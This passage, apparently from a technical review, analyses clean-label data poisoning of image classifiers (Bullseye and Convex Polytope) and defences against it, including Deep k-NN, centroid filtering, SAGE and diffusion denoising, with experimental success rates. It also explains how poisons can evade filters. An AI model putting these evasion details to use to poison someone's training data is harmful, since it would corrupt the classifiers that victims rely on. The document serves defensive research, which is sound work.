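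The first is the one described earlier, the share of correct predictions during clean training, which they call *ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA). If $f_{m,n}$ is the network from training run $m$ after epoch $n$, and $y_t$ is the target's true label, then

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 runs of 40 epochs each, or 4,000 predictions per image. The transfer learning experiments used the network's confidence in the true label instead of the count of correct predictions.

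The *dominant prediction score* is the share of predictions that go to the most common label, whether or not it is correct. A defender can compute it without knowing the image's true class.

The other two measures also depend on the poison class. The *poisoning distance* δ starts from a clean network with parameters $w$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the target when it has the poison class's label $y_p$. Then δ is the smallest step along that gradient that changes the target's label to the poison class:

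$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0 : f(x_t;\,w-\eta g)=y_p\}$$

This amounts to asking how large a single training step on the mislabelled target would have to be. Bullseye Polytope is meant to produce such a step with correctly labelled images, as explained earlier for a linear classifier.

The last measure, τ, is a lower bound on the share of poisons needed to keep the network at the altered parameters $w_p=w-\delta g$. The clean images pull the network away from those parameters, and the poisons have to cancel that pull. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient over the clean images at $w_p$, then

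$$\tau=\max\!\Big(\frac{w_p^\top\bar g}{K},\,0\Big)$$

where $K$ depends only on the number of classes and reflects a limit on how strongly the poisons can pull. The bound is a necessary condition, so an attack with more poisons than τ requires can still fail.

Xu and colleagues tested δ and τ only with gradient matching. They compared the easiest and hardest poison class for each of the ten target classes, and each measure differed in the expected direction in eight cases. Their Bullseye Polytope results are for EPA. Where the table has two figures, they are for different poison classes.

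| Victim | High EPA (expected to be hard) | Middle EPA | Low EPA (expected to be easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen extractor, CIFAR-10 | 49.8% | – | 94.7% |
| Trained from scratch, CIFAR-10 | 0%, 0% | 3%, 0% | 69%, 66% |
| Trained from scratch, TinyImageNet | 72%, 59% | 63%, 69% | 34%, 75% |

For the frozen extractor, Xu and colleagues kept only targets that all 100 clean runs classified correctly in their final epoch, so ordinary error can't explain the success rates. This is the clearest evidence that Bullseye Polytope works in the white-box setting. It succeeded on half of even the hardest targets, while Feature Collision succeeded on 1.2% of the hard targets and 28.4% of the easy ones.

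The CIFAR-10 result for training from scratch is more dramatic, but the figures are consistent with a sample of only four targets per group, with eight runs each. Clean networks usually misclassify the low-EPA targets, so some of the successes on them must be ordinary errors. But ordinary errors can't explain all of them if the same targets were used for both poison classes. A clean network gives each image only one label, so the rates at which clean networks assign these targets to the two classes could add up to at most 100%, whereas the observed success rates add up to 134%.

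This pattern could explain the benchmark's 2.33%. If Bullseye Polytope works against networks trained from scratch only when the target is an image that a CIFAR-10 network usually misclassifies, a random sample will contain very few such targets. But EPA failed to predict success on TinyImageNet, where one group of supposedly easy targets was the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, because the dataset has only 500 training images per class and the predictions fluctuate a lot during training.

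EPA also predicts success less precisely than the contrast between extreme groups suggests. On 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with success was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope and −0.14 for gradient matching. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in success that EPA accounts for, which is about a quarter for Bullseye Polytope and only 2% for gradient matching.

Xu and colleagues used only white-box attacks to measure the strongest possible threat, so their results don't show whether easy targets stay easy when the attacker has only substitute models. They also left out Convex Polytope because one attack took over an hour, compared with 100 seconds for Bullseye Polytope.

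### Newer feature extractors

These tests all use convolutional networks of a kind standard in the 2010s. There appear to be no published tests from 2025 or 2026 of either polytope attack on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, or on CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions. The closest recent work, *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), poisons the text that CLIP learns from during pre-training, whereas a polytope attack would alter the images that someone later uses to train a classifier on CLIP's features.

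The gap matters because an attacker who guesses which published extractor the victim uses can download it and compute the poisons in the victim's exact feature space, as in the white-box tests. Proposition 1 and the margin bound apply to any frozen extractor with a linear classifier, including a transformer. Published extractors also commonly take images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 49 times as many adjustable values as a CIFAR-10 image. Both points suggest that Bullseye Polytope could work well on them. However, an extractor trained on far more varied images may separate the victim's classes more clearly, and in the CIFAR-10 tests Convex Polytope did much worse on the more accurate extractors.

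## How well can a defender find and remove the poisons?

When a fine-tuning set of 500 images contains five polytope poisons, a simple filter can remove nearly all of them while losing only about 4% of the clean images. Filtering gets harder when the attacker uses more poisons or picks a target that belongs to none of the victim's classes. Methods that clean every image instead of removing suspicious ones have also stopped Bullseye Polytope in tests. But the attackers in these tests made their poisons without planning for a defence.

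### Two simple filters

A defender doesn't know the target, the poison class or the number of poisons. But to surround a frog in feature space, the poisons have to leave the other ships and move in among the frogs, and they still carry the label "ship". Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, proposed a filter called *Deep k-NN* that looks for this mismatch:

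1. Run every training image through the feature extractor.
2. For each image, find the k other training images with the nearest feature vectors.
3. Count the labels of these neighbours.
4. Drop the image if its own label is not the most common one. If its label ties for first place, keep it.

With k = 3, for example, the filter drops a poison whose neighbours are two frogs and a ship.

The choice of k matters because the poisons also count as one another's neighbours. If there are five poisons, each has at most four others among its neighbours. With k = 10, a poison deep among the frogs therefore has at least six frog neighbours, which is a majority. For this reason, Peri and colleagues want k to be more than twice the number of poisons. The defender doesn't know that number, so the researchers recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class. If k is much larger, the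 neighbours come from several classes and the filter starts to remove good images.

The simpler *centroid filter* computes the mean feature vector of each class and removes a fixed fraction μ of the images in that class, those farthest from the mean. It doesn't check which other class an image has moved toward.

### Results against Convex Polytope

Peri and colleagues tested these filters and three other defences on 102 sets of five Convex Polytope poisons, with the same eight victim architectures as the original experiment. They counted only attacks that had succeeded without a defence.

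| Defence | Poisons removed (of 510) | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN, k = 50 | 510 | 4.3% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Centroid filter | 509 | 9.1% | 99.0% | 93.4% |
| One-class SVM | 114 | 7.1% | 29.9% | 91.7% |
| Random removal | 47 | 10.0% | 33.2% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial training | – | – | 98.6% | 85.2% |

The one-class SVM draws a boundary around each class and removes the images outside it. *Adversarial training* leaves the poisons in place and trains the feature extractor on images perturbed to fool it. This makes the extractor less sensitive to small pixel changes but lowers accuracy by about nine points.

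Random removal stopped a third of the attacks even though it took out only 47 poisons, from at most 47 of the 102 sets. Losing one poison may therefore often be enough to break a Convex Polytope attack. But some attacks that succeeded once would fail by chance on a second training run, so counting only the attacks that first succeeded makes every defence look slightly better than it is.

Deep k-NN doesn't seem to hurt the victim's accuracy. Victims trained on data it had filtered were 2.6 percentage points more accurate than those that lost a random tenth of their data. The clean images it drops lie among images of another class, and a linear classifier may do better without them.

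### Why Bullseye Polytope is harder to filter out

Two of the lead researchers behind Convex Polytope, Chen Zhu and W. Ronny Huang, also worked on Deep k-NN. Aghakhani and colleagues later tested both filters on Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope. They stopped each attack after 800 iterations and averaged over 50 targets and eight victims with frozen extractors. These are the attack success rates that remained after Deep k-NN:

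| k | CP, 5 poisons | BP, 5 poisons | CP, 10 poisons | BP, 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 37.25% | 42.5% | 51.25% | 57.75% |
| 1 | 6.75% | 20.5% | 14% | 49.25% |
| 2 | 8% | 24.75% | 21.25% | 51.75% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 11.75% | 11% | 38.75% |
| 8 | 0% | 1.25% | 3.25% | 31.25% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0% | 2.25% | 26.5% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 22 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.25% |

(The paper's text gives a few different figures, such as 1.25% for ten Convex Polytope poisons at k = 8. The rates here come from its tables.)

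With five poisons, k = 10 stops both attacks almost completely. With ten poisons, Bullseye Polytope still succeeds 26.5% of the time at k = 10, and k has to rise to about 22 to stop it. Both values of k are roughly twice the number of poisons, as the rule predicts. The filter does slightly worse at k = 2 than at k = 1, probably because of ties. If a poison's two nearest neighbours are a frog and a ship, the filter keeps it at k = 2, but drops it at k = 1 if the frog is nearer.

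Bullseye Polytope seems to survive a small k because its poisons are close together in feature space. At k = 1, the filter removes an average of 4.28 of five Convex Polytope poisons but only 3.18 of five Bullseye poisons. The Bullseye poisons that remain must have a ship as their nearest neighbour. If those neighbours were ordinary ships in the usual part of feature space, a larger k would find more ships there and keep the poisons, but k = 10 removes 4.97 of five. The nearest ships must therefore mostly be other poisons, in a small group surrounded by images of other classes.

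The difference between the two objectives may be the reason, though nobody has tested this. Bullseye Polytope pulls all the poisons in the same direction in feature space, so they may end up close together among the frogs. Convex Polytope pulls hardest on the poisons with large weights, and these may end up alone among the frogs, where checking a single neighbour is enough to detect them.

Aghakhani and colleagues criticise Deep k-NN for discarding too many good images. At k = 10, it drops about 26 of the 500 images, only five of which are poisons. With ten poisons and k = 22, it drops about 31, including nearly all ten poisons. In both cases the victim loses about 21 clean images, or 4.3%, the same share that Peri and colleagues found at k = 50. This loss hardly depends on the attack, so a victim would lose roughly as many images by filtering a clean dataset. Given the accuracy figures above,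 the loss seems modest.

The centroid filter costs more:

| Fraction dropped (μ) | CP, 5 poisons | BP, 5 poisons | CP, 10 poisons | BP, 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.25% | 42.5% | 51.25% | 57.75% |
| 0.02 | 30.25% | 35% | 47.25% | 55% |
| 0.06 | 7.75% | 17.25% | 40.25% | 49.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.75% | 0.25% | 21.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.12 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 32.5% |
| 0.18 | 0% | 0% | 0.75% | 3% |
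| 0.20 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.25% |

To stop five poisons, the filter has to drop 10% of the data, and to stop ten it has to drop about 20%. It ranks the ships very well, though. At μ = 0.02 it drops one of the 50 ships, and that ship is essentially always a poison. At μ = 0.04 it drops two, and both are poisons. The filter loses so many clean images because it drops the same fraction of every class, so for each poisoned ship it also removes one clean image from each of the other nine classes.

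The ranking should get worse once poisons make up a large part of their class. Suppose the poisons are a share $q$ of the class, and their mean is a distance $D$ from the clean ships' mean. The mean of the whole class is then $qD$ from the clean ships' mean and $(1-q)D$ from the poisons' mean. If five of the 50 ships are poisons, these distances are $0.1D$ and $0.9D$, so the poisons stand out clearly. If 25 are poisons, both distances are $0.5D$, and neither group looks more unusual than the other.

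This fits the results of the test with 25 poisons, where the centroid filter dropped 40% of the dataset but lowered Bullseye Polytope's success rate only from 75% to 70%. If all 20 ships it dropped had been poisons, only five would have remained. Five poisons normally succeed less than half the time, which suggests that more than five remained. Aghakhani and colleagues give another reason for the small drop in success rate: removing clean images makes the remaining poisons more influential. Deep k-NN still found all 25 poisons once k reached about 50.

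### When neighbour voting fails

Deep k-NN needs enough correctly labelled images around the poisons to outvote them. If the fine-tuning set has fewer frog images than poisons, the most common label near a poison is likely to be "ship", whatever k is. Aghakhani and colleagues found that in that case most poisons passed the filter and the attack still worked.

A shortage of frogs can weaken the filter even when there are only five poisons. Peri and colleagues kept k at 100 and reduced the number of frogs while leaving 50 images in every other class. The filter became less reliable when there were fewer than about 35 frogs. Each neighbourhood then covered about a fifth of the dataset, so it probably could include enough clean ships to outnumber the frogs. Duplicating frog images until the class matched the others in size brought the filter's success rate back to nearly 100%. They tested this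 remedy on Convex Polytope with five poisons, a much easier case than one in which the poisons outnumber the frogs.

A target that belongs to no training class causes a different problem. For example, an attacker might want a face recognition system to accept someone who isn't enrolled. The poisons around such a target don't sit inside another class, so their neighbours may have many different labels.

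Aghakhani and colleagues used ten photographs of flowers as targets and ships as the poison class. At k = 50, which fully protects a CIFAR-10 target, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it required a k above 150, which removed more than 70 images. Of these, 45 were clean, which implies that about 25 were poisons.

The way the filter counts votes explains much of this. With 25 poisons, a poison can have the other 24 among its 50 nearest neighbours. The remaining 26 images may come from up to nine classes, and the filter drops the poison only if at least 25 of them belong to the same class. This almost never happens unless the target lies inside that class.

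De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, propose a filter that doesn't rely on a vote or, like the centroid filter, remove a fixed fraction of the images. It describes each image by the means and variances of its features at several depths of the network, describes each class the same way, and drops any image that is closer to another class than to its own. They argue that filters using only the last layer work only when there are few poisons, and report that theirs holds up against many poisons and large perturbations. It may still miss poisons aimed at a flower if the training set has no flower class, because it looks for images that have moved toward another class in that set.

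### Using a few known poisons

The newest comparison is in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that an expert has already inspected a few training images. By default, the defender has 22 verified examples: two clean images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two confirmed poisons.

Fitting a classifier to 22 images would lead to overfitting, so SAGE only measures similarity. It uses a separate feature extractor, trained on CIFAR-100 to place images with the same label close together. Let $s(x,j)$ be the cosine similarity between image $x$ and verified example $j$, and let $g_j$ be 1 if that example is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The score of $x$ is

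$$\hat g(x)=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s(x,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s(x,j)}}$$

where τ controls how strongly the closest examples dominate. SAGE drops $x$ if the score is at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 examples gets a score of 2/22, or 0.09, and stays. A ship's score probably depends mostly on whether it looks more like the two poisoned ships or the two clean ones. This would explain why SAGE needs verified clean images from every class. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead, it dropped 1,500 to 2,200 clean images rather than a few hundred.

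The table compares SAGE with four other defences against white-box Bullseye Polytope. The victim's network was a ResNet-18, and 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were poisons. *EPIC* drops images whose effect on training is unlike that of any others. *Meta-Sift* ranks images by how likely they are to be clean. *Confusion Training* adds randomly mislabelled images so that the network can't fit the clean data but still fits the poisons, which exposes them. The first three columns give the attack's success rate at different perturbation budgets, and the rest are for the 16/255 budget.

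| Defence | 8/255 | 16/255 | 22/255 | Clean accuracy | Images dropped | Poisons among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 95% | 94.58% | – | – |
| SAGE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93.75% | 832 | 496 |
| Deep k-NN | 20% | 0% | 10% | 93.89% | 363 | 176 |
| EPIC | 10% | 15% | 0% | 94.55% | 9,237 | 481 |
| Meta-Sift | 25% | 35% | 40% | 92.42% | 1,000 | 84 |
| Confusion Training | 45% | 70% | 25% | 93.34% | – | – |

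SAGE is the only defense that stopped every attack at all three budgets, and it lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 points. But each attack success rate comes from 20 trials, so even 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Deep k-NN's rates of 20%, 0% and 10% represent four, zero and two successful attacks, too few to show that it works better at one budget than another.

Deep k-NN stopped every attack at 16/255 after removing only about a third of the poisons. It probably removed those that had moved farthest toward the target, which shifted the average of the rest away from the target and back toward the ordinary ships.

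The comparison is a little unfair to two of the other methods. Meta-Sift is designed to pick out a small clean subset, but here it had to find the 1,000 worst images. Confusion Training was designed for backdoor attacks, whose poisons usually share a trigger.

Finding the two confirmed poisons that SAGE needs can also take a lot of work. If 1% of the images are poisons, an inspector who recognised every poison would need to check about 200 images on average to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this general kind. At that rate, the search would take about 1,400 images. Such an inspector might also pass a poison as clean, and the SAGE experiments don't test what happens then. In the original attack with five poisons, the defender would need to find two before SAGE could look for the other three.

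On Tiny ImageNet, with victims trained from scratch, SAGE lowered Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 30% (six successes) to 10% (two), a drop that chance could explain. SAGE found only 126 of the 250 poisons.

### Cleaning the images instead of removing them

A defender can also alter every training image slightly to try to destroy the perturbations. Random cropping and mirroring already do some of this. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) go further by adding random noise to each image and then removing it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The model restores what a normal photograph would contain, without the attacker's perturbation.

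With light noise, this defense reduced white-box Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100% to 0% over 100 trials at a budget of 16/255, while accuracy fell from 93.5% to 93.3%. The defender doesn't have to identify any poisons, so it shouldn't matter how many there are or whether the target has a class, though the tests don't cover those cases.

Hong and colleagues also tried other defences on the same attack. *Differentially private training*, which limits how much any single image can influence the network, left the attack with a success rate of 7%. FrieNDs, which adds noise chosen to do little harm to accuracy, left 10%. Deep k-NN left 25%, but they set k to 500, which is a tenth of the class size and less than half the value that Peri and colleagues' rule requires for the 500 poisons used.

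Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 96% of the time against adversarial training, which had stopped nearly all the Convex Polytope attacks in the earlier test. The results probably differ because the attackers had different knowledge. In the earlier test, by Peri and colleagues, the attacker made the poisons on ordinary networks, and the victim then used an adversarially trained extractor, which may represent images very differently. In the later test, the attacker knew the victim's extractor. Adversarial training may therefore have worked in the earlier test mainly because the poisons failed to transfer.

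*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for several ways of cleaning images. Its own method rebuilds each image from a fixed set of 512 learned pieces, which leaves little room for fine perturbations. When the victim fine-tuned a ResNet-18, this reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 46% to 0% and raised accuracy from 89.8% to 91.4%. Ordinary JPEG compression also reduced the success rate to 0%, with an accuracy of 90.4%, so this test doesn't show that a more elaborate cleaner is needed.

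EPIC did much worse here than in the SAGE comparison, leaving the attack with a 42% success rate and lowering accuracy to 82%. The two experiments used different training set-ups, and neither group explains the gap. Branch and colleagues also wrongly say that Bullseye Polytope uses a "fine-tuned generator" and cite unrelated papers for EPIC, so their figures for other groups' methods need independent confirmation.

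### What if the attacker expects the defence?

All the success rates in this section come from attacks that didn't take the defence into account. Aghakhani and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the two filters, and acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate both. Peri and colleagues present Deep k-NN as a baseline and call for attacks that adapt to it. Han and colleagues discuss how an attacker might try to evade SAGE but leave the experiments to future work.

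This gap matters because defences against adversarial examples have a poor record against attacks designed to evade them. Peri and colleagues recount that many of these defences worked by hiding the gradients that attackers relied on. Once researchers designed attacks that got around this, accuracy under attack fell to nearly zero for most of these defences. An attacker who has to get past a filter as well as surround the target would have less freedom, so adapting would probably make the poisoning succeed less often, but nobody has measured by how much.

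A mathematical guarantee would hold even against an attacker who knows the defence, and Hong and colleagues offer one for a more expensive version of their method. The defender trains many networks, each on a separately noised and denoised copy of the data, and lets them vote on the target's label. If σ is the noise level and the winning label gets at least a share $p$ of the votes, no change to the training data smaller than

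$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At the light noise level of 0.1, a 99% vote gives $R = 0.23$. A single poison that uses the full budget of 16/255 on every pixel value moves by about 3.5, and $R$ limits the total change over all the poisons. Denoising stopped these attacks in practice, but the guarantee covers only far smaller ones.
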